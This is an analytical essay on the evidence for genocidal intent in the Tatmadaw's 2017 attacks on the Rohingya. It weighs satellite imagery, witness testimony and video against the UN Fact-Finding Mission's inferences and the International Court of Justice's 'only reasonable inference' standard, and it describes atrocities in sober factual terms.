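The Tatmadaw denied responsibility for the fires and alleged that Rohingya militants and villagers had burned their own homes, as The Japan Times' *Satellite imagery shows mass destruction targeting Rohingya* (2017) reported. The selective pattern of burning cannot refute this, because Rohingya who set fire to their own homes would also have left Rakhine villages standing, so other evidence is needed to show who set the fires.

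Some of the evidence comes from the government's own statements. On 29 August 2017 an official Facebook page reported that ARSA had burned 30 houses in Wet Kyein, across the river from Min Gyi. UNOSAT later found about 900 destroyed structures in Wet Kyein and the neighbouring village tract. Even if the report was accurate, those 30 houses make up about 3 per cent of the total.

Human Rights Watch researchers interviewed more than 100 refugees for *Burma* (2017) and found no indication that Rohingya villagers or militants had burned their own villages. This is helpful but not decisive, because refugees had reasons not to mention it if they had. The Buddhist villagers who spoke to Reuters about Inn Din, however, had no reason to invent a story that incriminated their own community.

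Accounts of the fires are also hard to reconcile with the claim that villagers burned their own homes. Witnesses from many villages described soldiers using "launchers" that set buildings alight from a distance. At Chut Pyin, witnesses said soldiers forced six or seven men into a house and set it on fire. In several places, people who returned after the attacks found the burned bodies of elderly or disabled relatives in the ruins. Villagers would be much less likely to burn homes with their families inside than to burn empty ones to win sympathy.

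The timing of the fires in Ah Lel Than Kyaw also makes the inhabitants unlikely suspects. One witness said that the remaining inhabitants fled when the attack intensified on 27 August, and buildings there were still smouldering on 6 September, more than a week later. But if the fires had been burning since August, their timing would favour neither explanation, so the evidence from witnesses matters more.

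The accusation also had a precedent. During the 2012 anti-Muslim violence in the town of Kyaukpyu, local officials were present while Rakhine men set houses on fire. One official accused the Muslim residents of burning the houses and told them to leave. This suggests that officials were willing to make the accusation without good evidence, though it does not prove that the later accusation was false.

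This evidence rules out self-burning as a general explanation for damage in 392 settlements, although ARSA may have burned some buildings. Human Rights Watch noted that the government had offered no evidence for that explanation. In 2026 the Court found that Myanmar's soldiers had destroyed Rohingya villages and settlements, according to AFP's *Myanmar forces killed 'thousands of Rohingya', says top UN court* (2026).

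### Photographs, videos and social media posts

Refugees and others gave the Mission many photographs and videos, some of which they had recorded secretly. A picture of a burned house or a dead body may come from another village, year or country, or may have been altered. Investigators therefore have to establish where each file came from, when and where it was recorded, and whether its contents fit the supposed event.

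The Mission committed to using only material it could authenticate. Its staff had forensic expertise, and it took specialist advice on digital verification. This worked better for some villages than for others.

The video from Chut Pyin was among the more useful. It was time-stamped 29 August 2017, two days after the attack, and showed injured Rohingya describing what had happened. A time stamp alone proves little because people can change the device's clock, but forensic analysis found gunshot wounds and other serious injuries consistent with the testimony. Other footage, said to show mass graves of people from Chut Pyin, contained patches of freshly disturbed earth.

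Footage from Gu Dar Pyin, in Buthidaung, showed blackened and swollen human heads. The decomposition matched the accounts of villagers who had gone back days after the attack and found bodies in shallow pits. The footage supported their claim that people had died there, but could not establish how many or who had killed them.

At Maung Nu, where soldiers reportedly executed dozens of men and boys, the Mission had much less evidence. It reviewed footage of tarpaulin bags just below ground, with a decomposing leg protruding from one. The Mission could not independently verify the location or date of the footage, but used it because details such as patches of blood and women's headscarves matched what witnesses had described.

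This is hard to reconcile with the Mission's commitment to use only authenticated material. It also risks the circularity that affected some of the interview evidence, because if investigators accept a video on the grounds that it fits the testimony, the video cannot add much support to that testimony. The Mission did disclose the problem, and its finding about Maung Nu does not depend on the video. The Mission also had accounts from people who were in the compound, and satellite images showed more than 320 burned structures in Maung Nu and the next village.

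The government's Information Committee announced ARSA attacks on Facebook as they were happening, often with a time and place, so the Mission could compare these announcements with what witnesses had heard. The posts also helped the Mission judge later claims. The government did not initially report any ARSA attack at Gu Dar Pyin. In February 2018, after the Associated Press reported mass graves there, a state newspaper said that ARSA and some 500 villagers had attacked security forces on 28 August. The earlier silence does not disprove this, and the Mission had unverified reports of an explosion near a bridge. But it would have been strange for the daily announcements to leave out an attack by hundreds of people.

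Posts can also disappear. One that Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, the commander-in-chief, published on 2 September 2017 was no longer online when the Mission reported, but the Mission had kept a copy. The Mission still had to judge what the post revealed about his aims.

### How testimony and images check each other

An image is a good test of a witness's account when it could have shown the account to be wrong. A picture of Min Gyi intact on 5 September would have disproved the accounts of an attack on 30 August. The two published images, from May and September, were a much weaker test of timing because they fit an attack on almost any date that summer. They were a much stricter test of location. Witnesses said soldiers had burned the Rohingya hamlets, and the images showed those hamlets in ruins and the Rakhine village intact.

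The images also covered villages that had no refugees in Bangladesh to interview. UNOSAT's count shows that the burning described by the Mission's witnesses was widespread, but not that the killing was equally widespread, because a burned village looks the same from above whether all its inhabitants escaped or hundreds died.

Testimony, in turn, supplied facts that the images lacked. Satellite images don't show the ethnicity of the people living in a house, so even the finding that the burning was selective depended on knowing who lived where. Mistakes in that information could have made the pattern look clearer than it was, although mistakes about a few villages would not have changed the overall result.

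Agreement between two sources is much weaker evidence if one copied the other or both relied on a third. UNOSAT published the figure of 392 villages in March 2018. The same figure appears in *Mapping conditions in Rakhine State* (2019), in later Reuters reporting and, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, in the Court's judgment. These all repeat UNOSAT's count, so a mistake in its analysis could have spread to all of them.

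Different analysts may also depend on the same satellites. European Space Imaging's *Myanmar Satellite Images Show Massive Fire Destruction* (2017) describes a picture from DigitalGlobe's GeoEye-1 that showed 700 burned buildings in the Rohingya village of Chein Khar Li. UNOSAT also used GeoEye-1. If two teams study the same picture, the second can catch the first team's counting errors, but neither can catch a wrong date provided by the supplier.

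The images were in one respect easier to check than the interviews, because other analysts could obtain commercial images and repeat the work, while the interview records remained confidential. The Mechanism also gave satellite images and other geospatial data to both parties in the case before the Court (IIMM, 2026), so Myanmar's lawyers could examine some of this evidence themselves.

Two pieces of evidence can also depend on the same person. The injured villagers in the Chut Pyin video may have told the same story to the Mission's interviewers, in which case the video and the interviews count as one account. Their visible wounds are additional evidence because a camera recorded them within days of the injuries.

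The evidence from Inn Din was much more independent. In September 2017 the wife of one of the ten men told the Mission that soldiers had made the men sit in rows on the beach with their hands tied. Reuters did not publish its photographs of the bound captives until February 2018, so she could not have taken her account from the news. The elder who supplied a photograph belonged to the Buddhist community, some of whose members had taken part in the killing. The military also admitted the killing, although it had strong reasons to deny it.

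## From repeated attacks to an inference of genocidal intent

The Mission had established from interviews and satellite images what soldiers did in particular villages. To infer genocidal intent, it had to show first that the attacks were organised, and then that their purpose was to destroy the Rohingya. The evidence of organisation is strong, but the evidence of purpose is more open to dispute, because an army trying to drive a people out would do many of the same things.

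### The same attack in many places

Survivors from all three townships of northern Rakhine State described similar attacks. In its detailed findings for the UN Human Rights Council, the Mission pointed to similarities in the timing, the order of events, the weapons, the help soldiers got from police and Rakhine villagers, and how these groups divided tasks. For example, mass gang rapes took place in at least ten village tracts (administrative groups of villages) between 25 August and mid-September 2017.

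The Tatmadaw had used the same method nine months earlier. On 12 November 2016, soldiers in helicopters fired on Dar Gyi Zar, a group of hamlets in northern Maungdaw. Up to 200 soldiers entered the next morning, shot people as they ran and burned nearly all the houses. They made up to 200 captured villagers kneel in a paddy field, then separated the men and older boys from the rest. The women, shut in a house nearby, heard gunfire and screams. Witnesses later saw about 40 burned bodies, possibly more, in piles. At Min Gyi in August 2017, soldiers again separated the men from the women, shot the men and burned the bodies.

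A government commission led by the vice-president cleared the security forces of wrongdoing in the 2016 operations. So by August 2017, the army's leaders knew what refugees had accused their troops of, and the state had defended the operations as lawful.

The Tatmadaw prepared on a larger scale for 2017. On 10 August, two weeks before ARSA attacked, it airlifted more than 1,600 soldiers of the 33rd and 99th Light Infantry Divisions from northern Myanmar to Rakhine State. It also attached up to nine more battalions and up to 60 tanks and armoured personnel carriers to the command responsible for Buthidaung, and moved in eight helicopters.

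The authorities also disarmed the Rohingya while arming the Rakhine. Security forces searched Rohingya houses and took knives, including those for cleaning fish, and the government trained Rakhine police recruits and militias. A deputy minister told parliament in January 2018 that 34 new militia groups had formed in the area after October 2016, and that the Tatmadaw had armed three of them.

Much of this was public. National media reported the airlift, and the state government announced an operation in the Mayu mountains, where the authorities said they had found ARSA camps. An army that expects insurgents to attack will also send troops and confiscate weapons, and ARSA did attack. The Mission counted the removal of fences around Rohingya homes as preparation too, but this began with an order of 9 June 2016, four months before ARSA's first attack. The date weakens the official claim that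 the fences were removed for security, but it also makes the order hard to treat as a step in a plan for August 2017.

The Mission's wording allowed for this. It concluded that the Tatmadaw had planned the operations, "or at least the ability to carry out a large and widespread operation", well in advance. The second, more cautious claim is much easier to defend. A contingency plan for the next ARSA attack would explain why troops moved within hours on 25 August, but we would still not know what the plan required them to do to villagers.

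The chain of command helps to show who was responsible. Only the most senior officers could have moved two divisions across the country and combined the army, navy and air force. During operations, the Tatmadaw also controlled the Border Guard Police and the new Rakhine police recruits serving under them. The Mission concluded that the army as a whole carried out the operations, from the commander-in-chief down to the foot soldiers. This is good evidence that senior officers could have stopped the violence, which lasted more than two months, but weaker evidence of what they ordered, because the Mission did not have the orders.

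### Policy or indiscipline

Soldiers sometimes commit atrocities that their commanders neither want nor expect. If this had happened in Rakhine State, some units should have behaved much worse than others, officers should have tried to regain control, and the army should have punished at least the worst offenders. If the violence was policy, it should have looked similar across units, involved officers and bases, and stopped when commanders wanted it to.

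Much of the sexual violence fits the second description. Soldiers took women to military compounds and held them there for days, which the officers in charge could hardly have missed. Several witnesses said soldiers had asked village administrators to supply women. At Chin Tha Mar in Buthidaung, someone announced by megaphone that young women should come to the army camp to learn sewing. Seven girls went, and a witness said nobody saw them again.

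A better test came in January 2019, when the Arakan Army, an ethnic Rakhine insurgent group, attacked four police posts in northern Buthidaung and killed 13 officers. The Tatmadaw sent in several divisions, including the 33rd and part of the 99th. The provocation was similar to the one before the earlier mass rapes, and some of the units were the same. But in a paper on sexual violence in Myanmar's conflicts, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2019) found no evidence of mass sexual violence against civilians in this campaign. The Mission inferred that senior commanders seemed able to turn such violence "on and off at will".

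This comparison has two problems. The Mission had heard second-hand reports that soldiers had abducted and raped women, and Rakhine victims had reasons to stay silent. Soldiers may also have hated the Rohingya more than the Rakhine, and so treated the two groups differently without being ordered to. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against general indiscipline, but weaker evidence against the possibility that commanders let their men act on their hatred in 2017.

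The attacks could have been deliberate policy without being meant to destroy the group. In the same paper, the Mission wrote that the near-identical methods showed a strategy to "intimidate, terrorise and punish a civilian population and force them to flee". That describes expulsion, so the Mission needed further evidence to conclude that the aim was to destroy the group. In 2018 it grouped this evidence into five sets of factors, based on earlier judgments about Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia.

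One way to weigh each factor is to ask how many times more probable it would be if commanders meant to destroy the Rohingya than if they meant only to expel them. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not help distinguish the two aims, however shocking it is.

### Persecution and hate speech

The first set of factors was the long persecution of the Rohingya and the hatred that went with it. For years, politicians, monks and officials had described them as illegal immigrants whose birth rates threatened the nation. In one extreme example from the UN Human Rights Council's main report of 2018, an official publication of the main Rakhine nationalist party cited Hitler in November 2012 and argued that "inhuman acts" were sometimes necessary to "maintain a race". After that year's violence, public figures also increasingly called the Rohingya terrorists.

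The state did more than tolerate this. Border police escorted Ashin Wirathu, a monk known for inciting hatred of Muslims, around northern Rakhine State in May 2017. He returned in July and held meetings at Zay Di Pyin and Chut Pyin. Within weeks, soldiers attacked Rohingya in both places.

Around 1 August, Rakhine villagers put a barbed-wire fence around a Rohingya hamlet at Zay Di Pyin while security forces looked on. The blockade lasted about a month, and people inside ran out of firewood and ate raw rice. But after the Rohingya complained, security forces escorted a few men to a nearby village to buy food. The security forces would probably not have done this if they had meant to starve the residents to death.

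The Mission argued that a political doctrine of oppression, together with leaders' failure to condemn hatred of the Rohingya, could support an inference of genocidal intent. The tribunal for Rwanda had reasoned similarly. Dehumanising language makes it easier for soldiers to kill, and it makes it much more credible that they attacked the Rohingya as a group. But people who want to expel a minority also call its members foreigners and terrorists. Myanmar's governments had persecuted the Rohingya for decades without killing them on this scale, so persecution alone does little to explain what changed in 2017.

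### What commanders and soldiers said

The most explicit statements came from people with little authority. A police officer who took part in the operations wrote on Facebook that he had long wanted to kill "these Kalar", a slur for people of South Asian descent, and had only now been able to. Survivors heard attackers shout "we will kill you all", but also "go away" and "you don't belong here". The Mission compared such remarks with evidence from Rwanda, where judges had taken into account attackers' songs about exterminating the Tutsi.

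Soldiers made similar remarks in parts of Myanmar where the Mission did not infer genocidal intent. The Mission's paper on sexual violence reports that a witness in Kachin State heard soldiers who were raping two teenage girls say that they would torture Kachin women "until you are extinct". It also reports that, during forced labour, other soldiers told Shan women that they did not want their children to be Shan. If these remarks do not show a plan to destroy the Kachin or the Shan, similar remarks to Rohingya women cannot show much about commanders' plans either.

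Some politicians were just as explicit. At a rally in Yangon in 2015, Nay Myo Wai, the leader of a small nationalist party, told a cheering crowd to shoot, kill and bury the Rohingya, but he did not command any troops. Thein Sein had power as president in 2012, but that July he proposed handing the Rohingya over to the UN refugee agency. This would have removed them from the country without killing them.

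Senior General Min Aung Hlaing's words matter most because he commanded the operations. In his Facebook post of 2 September 2017, he called the "Bengali problem" an "unfinished job" that the government was taking great care to solve. He often traced this problem to 1942, when Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine massacred each other.

This statement undermines the official account that the Tatmadaw was only responding to ARSA, which did not exist in 1942. It shows that Min Aung Hlaing connected the operations with the presence of the Rohingya in general. But he did not say how he wanted to finish the job. Earlier governments had excluded the Rohingya from citizenship, and large numbers had been forced from their homes in the 1970s and 1990s, so he could easily have meant removing them.

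This evidence therefore has a gap. The people who spoke openly of killing the Rohingya did not direct the operations, and the man who directed them spoke more vaguely. The Mission tried to close the gap by arguing that leaders who neither condemned such threats nor punished attacks had in effect approved of them. This is reasonable, but leaders can approve of violence against a group without intending to destroy it.

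One officer did threaten to kill Rohingya shortly before the attacks. On 22 August 2017, a commander in the 33rd Division told Rohingya elders at Chut Pyin that soldiers would kill them, as had happened to villagers in northern Myanmar, unless they accepted national verification cards. Many Rohingya refused these identity documents because they feared the cards would mark them as immigrants. The elders also refused, and soldiers attacked the village five days later.

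The Mission argued in the UN Human Rights Council's 2019 report that such threats indicated genocidal intent because officials addressed the elders as representatives of the Rohingya. The way officials addressed them supports only one part of the legal definition of genocide, that the victims were chosen as members of a group. The commander threatened to kill people unless they accepted a document, which suggests that he wanted them to submit. He also compared them to villagers in the north, where the Mission had not found genocide. The threat is better evidence that the army was willing to massacre civilians than that it had already decided to destroy the Rohingya.

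### Plans to change Rakhine's population

The third set of factors concerned the authorities' efforts to reduce the Rohingya share of the population. These included the restrictions on marriage and childbearing, the "model villages" the government had been building for Buddhist settlers on confiscated land since the 1990s, and the plans to resettle other communities on Rohingya land after the 2017 attacks. Officials justified the birth restrictions by saying that Rohingya birth rates were uncontrollable, but the 2014 census indicated that the Muslim share of Myanmar's population had not meaningfully increased in recent decades.

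These policies are strong evidence that the authorities wanted fewer Rohingya in Rakhine State. The Mission accepted that this did not by itself prove genocidal intent, since a government can reduce a group in one area without destroying it. Other policies suggest that the authorities aimed to control or remove the Rohingya. In March 2017, for example, officials in Maungdaw decided that only people with verification cards could fish. This took food and income from people who refused the cards, but they could regain both by accepting one.

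To link a plan of exclusion to destruction, the Mission cited a 1996 decision by the Yugoslav tribunal on the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić. The judges had found that a violent plan for an ethnically homogeneous state could support an inference that the planners contemplated destroying the groups they excluded. But the precedent is weaker than it looks. The decision only reviewed the indictments, and after the full trial, in 2016, the tribunal convicted Karadžić of genocide at Srebrenica but acquitted him of genocide in other Bosnian municipalities, where Serb forces had violently expelled Muslims and Croats.

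### Who the soldiers chose to attack

The Mission's fourth set of factors was evidence of an organised plan. It relied on the preparations, the consistency of the attacks and the choice of victims. Soldiers raped women and girls of reproductive age and killed children. The Mission also saw signs that they had singled out educated, wealthy and influential men, which would have made it harder for the community to rebuild itself.

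Extortion is a more ordinary explanation for the evidence about wealthy men, at least for the months before August 2017. Security forces often arrested them as supposed ARSA members and then released them for a bribe. One Rohingya man told the Mission that the authorities treated people as bad until they paid. The Mission itself suggested that extortion might explain why the wealthiest were often the ones arrested.

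The killing of children is much harder to explain in this way. Soldiers had nothing to gain from it financially, and small children were no military threat. Soldiers could still have killed children to terrify other families into leaving, but a plan to destroy the group would explain the killings more directly.

### Brutality and sexual violence

The fifth set of factors was the extreme brutality of the attacks. Soldiers made no effort to distinguish ARSA fighters from civilians, and killed babies, pregnant women and elderly people. The Mission relied on a Rwandan judgment that a brutal attack on several thousand members of an ethnic group was itself a sign of intent to destroy the group.

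Applying this rule mechanically would be a mistake. The Tatmadaw had also killed, tortured and gang-raped civilians in Kachin and Shan States, though on a smaller scale. An army can use terror to punish people or make them flee, and more extreme terror may achieve this better. Brutality is stronger evidence of genocidal intent when it does little to serve these aims.

The sexual violence includes evidence of both kinds. Most victims were between about 13 and 25 years old, but soldiers often choose young women in wars where nobody alleges genocide, so this says little about a plan to prevent births. In 2018 the Mission could not tell whether soldiers had specifically targeted pregnant women. The mutilation of women's genitals is stronger evidence because it can leave them unable to have children. One woman needed a hysterectomy in Bangladesh because of her injuries. The Mission also saw so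 many bite scars on survivors' faces and bodies that it thought the soldiers had left them deliberately as a kind of brand, though a brand is meant to humiliate someone who will live.

The Mission used the sexual violence in three of its five sets of factors: as evidence of what perpetrators said, of an organised plan, and of brutality. This is sound if each use draws on a different fact. A soldier's words during a rape, for example, can reveal something that the rape itself does not. But counting the same fact several times overstates the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the mass rapes are three times as probable under a plan of destruction as under a plan of expulsion. They then favour destruction by 3 to 1, but an investigator who counts them under three headings as though they were independent would get 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1.

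### The explanations the Mission rejected

The Mission considered three other explanations for the operations. The first, the official one, was that the Tatmadaw was fighting terrorism. On this account, emptying the villages would let the authorities rebuild them near security posts, screen returning refugees for militants and make everyone accept verification cards.

The Mission replied that ARSA was small and posed a limited threat, and that the Tatmadaw knew this. Soldiers could have dealt with it through far more limited means, and only an army that regarded every Rohingya as a terrorist would have needed to destroy whole communities. In 2016, soldiers also raped women in Buthidaung, although the operations were supposed to be in Maungdaw.

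This shows that a lawful counterinsurgency campaign cannot explain what happened, but an unlawful one is harder to rule out. The Tatmadaw had long attacked civilians to weaken armed groups. The Mission noted in its paper on sexual violence that in northern Myanmar the army seemed to treat every member of an ethnic minority as a supporter of that minority's rebels. It had also cleared villages and burned land there. Killing babies and systematically destroying settlements go well beyond what even this policy would seem to require, but disproportionate force is weaker evidence of genocidal intent when an army has this record.

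The second alternative explanation was demographic change, which the authorities had pursued for years through discriminatory but mostly non-violent means. The Mission argued that this goal did not require them to kill more than 10,000 people or rape women systematically. This is a good argument against gradual change as the explanation, but a weaker one if the authorities had decided to change the population quickly.

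Such a decision would amount to expulsion, the third alternative and by far the most serious. The Mission dealt with it in one paragraph, arguing that the scale and brutality of the violence, the demolition of villages and the decades of dehumanisation made it "difficult" to regard expulsion as a reasonable explanation.

This inference is too quick, because armies also use large-scale violence to expel people, and demolishing their villages keeps them from coming back. Shortly before the attacks, a Rakhine man warned a Rohingya friend at Zay Di Pyin that the government was "planning to drive away your people". But another Rohingya man heard from a Rakhine neighbour that soldiers were coming to kill every Muslim, and both warnings may only have been rumours. The outcome also looks more like expulsion. If about 10,000 people died and 725,000 fled, the dead were roughly 1.4 per cent of those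 who died or fled.

But the outcome does not settle the question, because genocidal intent can cover part of a group and does not depend on success. At Srebrenica in 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed the men and boys and bused the women and younger children away, and the Yugoslav tribunal still found genocide. The best evidence of whether soldiers aimed to destroy the group or expel it is how they treated people who were already fleeing or captured. At Min Gyi, they shot people in the river, killed captured men and locked women in burning houses. If soldiers only wanted villagers to leave, they had no need to stop them. A massacre might still frighten the next village into leaving, so expulsion remains possible, but this evidence is much stronger than the hate speech or the population policies.

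The Mission did not discuss revenge as a separate explanation, although ARSA had just killed twelve members of the security forces and some soldiers were surely angry. Spontaneous revenge does not easily explain the troop movements beforehand, the coordination across three townships or the bulldozing months later. Planned collective punishment explains them better, and the Mission said in 2019 that one purpose of the violence was to punish.

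At the end of its analysis, the Mission asked what the authorities would have done if they had wanted to destroy the Rohingya, and wrote that their actual actions read as "a veritable check-list". The list included dehumanising rhetoric, methodical planning, mass killing, mass displacement and the destruction of homes. This shows that the evidence is consistent with genocide, but nearly everything on the list would also appear on a checklist for violent expulsion, with mass displacement at the top. The Mission needed to compare the two lists and focus on the differences.

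### Destroying a community or destroying its members

The Mission did not always use "destruction" in the same sense. When it set out the law, it limited the term to physical or biological destruction. But in paragraph 941 of the detailed findings, it concluded that the sexual violence was partly an effort "to weaken the social cohesion of the Rohingya community". It added that this effort was meant to contribute to the destruction of the Rohingya as a group and the breakdown of their way of life.

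A community can lose its cohesion and way of life while its members survive, for example if families scatter, villages disappear and customs die out. Lawyers often call the deliberate destruction of these things cultural genocide, which the International Court of Justice has held to be outside the Genocide Convention. If paragraph 941 describes what the soldiers were trying to do, their aim was not genocide as the Court understands it.

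Other passages have the same ambiguity. The Mission wrote that rape was aimed at destroying "the very fabric of the community". In paragraph 1438, it rejected expulsion as an explanation partly because of the physical destruction of "Rohingya life as it once was", meaning villages and homes. In 2019, Myanmar's lawyers stressed the distinction between physical and cultural genocide and pointed to that paragraph, according to the international lawyer Deen-Racsmány (2026) in *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal “Intent to Destroy”*.

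There are two ways to defend the Mission. The first is to accept the Court's definition and treat social breakdown as a means of physical or biological destruction. Rohingya women who have been raped are less likely to marry, and some husbands have rejected wives who were raped, so an attack on social ties could also reduce births. Similarly, the Mission argued that a community driven from its land might never be able to re-form. On this reading, paragraph 941 is one piece of evidence about a larger aim.

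This defence works only if the soldiers or their commanders were trying to cause these later consequences, and the Mission had little direct evidence that they were.

The other defence is that the Court's definition is wrong. Deen-Racsmány notes that the Convention refers to an intent to "destroy" a group and does not say "physically". Treaty interpretation normally begins with the ordinary meaning of the words in context, but the Yugoslav tribunal and the Court took the narrower meaning from the treaty's drafting records, which interpreters are supposed to use only as a supplement. Several scholars have made similar criticisms, and Mexico rejected the Court's interpretation when it intervened in South Africa's case against Israel.

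The wording of the Convention gives this argument some support. The drafters specified physical destruction in the clause on living conditions, which suggests that they could have done the same in the general definition of intent if they had wanted to. But they also decided to leave cultural genocide out of the treaty, so a broader definition would need to explain where the destruction of a group's social existence ends and the destruction of its culture begins.

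The Mission connected expulsion with destruction by using a passage from a 2005 Yugoslav tribunal judgment. Deen-Racsmány lists that passage among the judicial dissents from the narrow view. The Mission therefore stated the orthodox definition and then relied, at the most difficult point in its argument, on judges sceptical of it.

Both sides accepted the narrow definition before the Court, so a finding of genocide there could not rest on damage to social cohesion alone. The evidence least open to this objection is of direct physical harm: the killing of captives and children, the burning of people in locked houses and the mutilation of women's reproductive organs.

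### What changed in 2019

The Mission became more confident after another year of work. In 2018 it had identified factors that could support a case against individuals. In its detailed findings, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2019) found reasonable grounds to conclude that Myanmar itself had breached its obligation not to commit genocide.

This changed whose intent the Mission had to establish. In 2018 it had tied intent to particular perpetrators. It now argued that, under the law of state responsibility, it could attribute genocide to an organ of the state, such as the Tatmadaw, without identifying the individuals responsible. It could establish intent from a state plan or infer it from a pattern of conduct. This rule makes sense for deciding responsibility, since a state should not escape liability by hiding its planners' names. But an army's intent still has to come from the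 people who direct it, and leaving out their names does not make their purpose easier to infer.

The Mission also revised its list of factors, keeping versions of the original five and adding two: the scale and nature of the sexual violence, and the state's failure to investigate and prosecute. The paper on sexual violence gives the reasons for the first addition, including the killing of women and girls, the choice of victims of reproductive age and the injuries to their reproductive organs. Most of the evidence for this factor was already in the 2018 findings.

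The two 2019 papers also differ on the prevention of births. The Mission concluded in the paper on sexual violence that the attacks indicated an intent to destroy the group by means that included preventing births. In the detailed findings, it said only that the Rohingya "may also have been victims" of measures to prevent births.

The failure to punish was a more substantial addition. The Mission discussed the punishment of only seven soldiers, who were convicted over the killings at Inn Din. They were sentenced to ten years, but Min Aung Hlaing pardoned them and they were free in less than a year. Media reports quoted him as saying he had removed the head of the Western Command for responding too slowly to early warnings of attacks, not for abuses by the troops.

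Myanmar set up an Independent Commission of Enquiry in 2018. By the time the Mission reported in 2019, the commission had made one trip to Rakhine State, where it interviewed between eight and ten victims with security forces present. It had not visited the refugee camps in Bangladesh.

Failure to punish is good evidence against indiscipline. A general whose soldiers had massacred civilians against his wishes would have reasons to punish them, if only to restore control. It is much less useful for separating destruction from expulsion, because a government that had ordered either would protect the people who carried it out. The Tatmadaw also rarely punished soldiers for crimes against other minorities, so impunity was to be expected whatever the purpose of these operations. (The Convention separately requires states to punish genocide, and the Mission found that Myanmar had breached this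 duty too. That finding depends on there having been a genocide to punish.)

According to UN News' *Genocide threat for Myanmar's Rohingya greater than ever*, the Mission also said that the evidence of the state's genocidal intent had grown stronger. Some of the new evidence was valuable. Ethnic Rakhine, Mro and Khumi witnesses, who had less reason than the refugees to exaggerate, supported the finding that the attacks had been violent and targeted. The comparison with the Arakan Army conflict strengthened the case that commanders controlled the sexual violence. Both help establish that the attacks were deliberate, which was already the stronger part of the Mission's case.

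Other grounds were weaker. In a summary of its conclusions, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar listed Myanmar's "prior commission of genocide" as one reason to think the evidence of genocidal intent had strengthened. Genocide by definition requires genocidal intent, so this reason assumes part of what the Mission was trying to prove. An earlier genocide could be a reason to suspect that the intent had continued, but it cannot be additional evidence that the intent existed to begin with.

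The Mission concluded that the state still had genocidal intent in 2019. It relied on the continuing denial of citizenship, the restrictions on movement and aid, the hate speech, the lack of accountability, and the destruction and seizure of land. By April 2019, the number of destroyed structures had risen to an estimated 40,600. Yet about 600,000 Rohingya remained in Rakhine State, within the army's reach. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar's *Detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2019) says that the Mission had not documented violations in the past year as grave as those of 2017. Persecution and a determination to prevent refugees from returning explain this period at least as well as a continuing plan to destroy the group.

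In its boldest change, the Mission rejected all other explanations in 2019, saying that there was "no reasonable conclusion to draw" from the state's conduct except genocidal intent. This is close to the test that criminal courts apply, under which genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. The Mission offered no new argument against the explanation that the state's aim was expulsion. It referred readers back to the five paragraphs of its 2018 findings in which it had called that explanation difficult to accept.

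## Must intent be the only reasonable inference, or just a reasonable one?

The Mission never properly ruled out the possibility that the Tatmadaw meant only to drive the Rohingya out. How much this weakens its conclusion depends on the standard of inference. If genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, the finding fails as long as an intent to expel could also reasonably explain the evidence. A looser standard requires only that genocidal intent be one reasonable explanation, so the finding could stand even if expulsion were another.

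### The strict test and its precedents

The strict test comes from criminal trials. If the evidence against a defendant is circumstantial and an innocent explanation is also reasonable, there is reasonable doubt and the judges must acquit. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the same reasoning to a defendant's state of mind.

In 2001, for example, trial judges convicted the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić of genocide and sentenced him to 46 years in prison. His corps had supplied men and vehicles for the Srebrenica massacre. In 2004 the appeal judges held that the evidence showed he knew others intended to destroy the Muslims of Srebrenica, but not that he shared their intent. They convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide instead and cut his sentence to 35 years.

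The International Court of Justice adopted a similar test for states when Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia of genocide. Paragraph 373 of its judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), accepts two ways of proving intent. The accusing state can convincingly demonstrate a general plan to destroy the group. Otherwise it must rely on particular circumstances, and a pattern of conduct is evidence of intent only if it "could only point to the existence of such intent".

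Bosnia's case mostly failed this test. The Court accepted that Serb forces had killed, raped, tortured and deported Muslims on an enormous scale, and had besieged Sarajevo and other towns, but it found genocidal intent only at Srebrenica. The judges gave weight to a UN human rights investigator's description of the shelling of towns and the cutting off of food as a way to make Muslims and Croats flee. The aim of expelling these groups was enough to explain the sieges, without an intent to destroy the groups.

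If we took the 2007 wording literally, nobody could ever infer intent from conduct, because it is always possible to imagine another explanation. In paragraph 148 of its 2015 judgment on Croatia's claim against Serbia, the Court explained that the alternatives had to be reasonable. According to a summary by the Croatian government, it is therefore "necessary and sufficient" that genocidal intent is the only inference anyone could reasonably draw from the acts. "Sufficient" means that a state can win without finding a written plan.

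*Separate opinion of Judge Keith* recounts that Croatia listed 16 factors and argued that each was enough to show genocidal intent. Croatia still lost, because the Court concluded that Serb forces had used violence mainly to force Croats out of areas they wanted for a Serb state. The factors do little to show genocidal intent if a campaign of expulsion would have produced all of them.

The Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor had charged Slobodan Milošević, the former Serbian president, with genocide in Bosnia but not in Croatia. The ICJ's *Application of Genocide Convention (Judgment)* (2015) also treats the lack of a genocide charge for Croatia as significant, though not decisive. Croatia objected that prosecutors leave out charges for many reasons. This seems right, so the missing charge is modest evidence at best.

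Croatia also asked the Court to draw adverse conclusions from Serbia's failure to explain events in territory it had controlled. The judges refused. Serbia had a duty to cooperate in producing evidence, and had handed over about 200 documents, but Croatia had to prove the facts it alleged. An accused state can therefore benefit from a reasonable alternative explanation without proving it. This makes the test especially hard to meet in a case like Myanmar's, where the government holds the orders that would show which explanation is true.

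Some critics think the test is too demanding. Khan Khalid Adnan, a barrister writing for Opinio Juris, argues that it favours accused states because they can nearly always offer another account of an atrocity, such as counter-terrorism or a loss of control over their troops. But the alternative also has to fit the evidence. Loss of control, for instance, does not explain well attacks that involved the navy and the air force as well as two divisions. Adnan's objection is more persuasive when the alternative is that the state intended to expel the group, because that explanation fits most of the evidence in most cases of this kind.

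The main argument for the test is that genocide is a grave accusation. Horrifying evidence can also tempt people to assume the worst motive, and the test requires them to consider others. Shortly before the Court's 2026 judgment on Myanmar, Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, made a more political argument when he warned the Court not to lower the threshold. According to Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, Waltz feared that others could use a weaker standard against the United States and its allies. That gives some governments a reason to prefer a strict test, but it has no bearing on how well the test identifies genocide.

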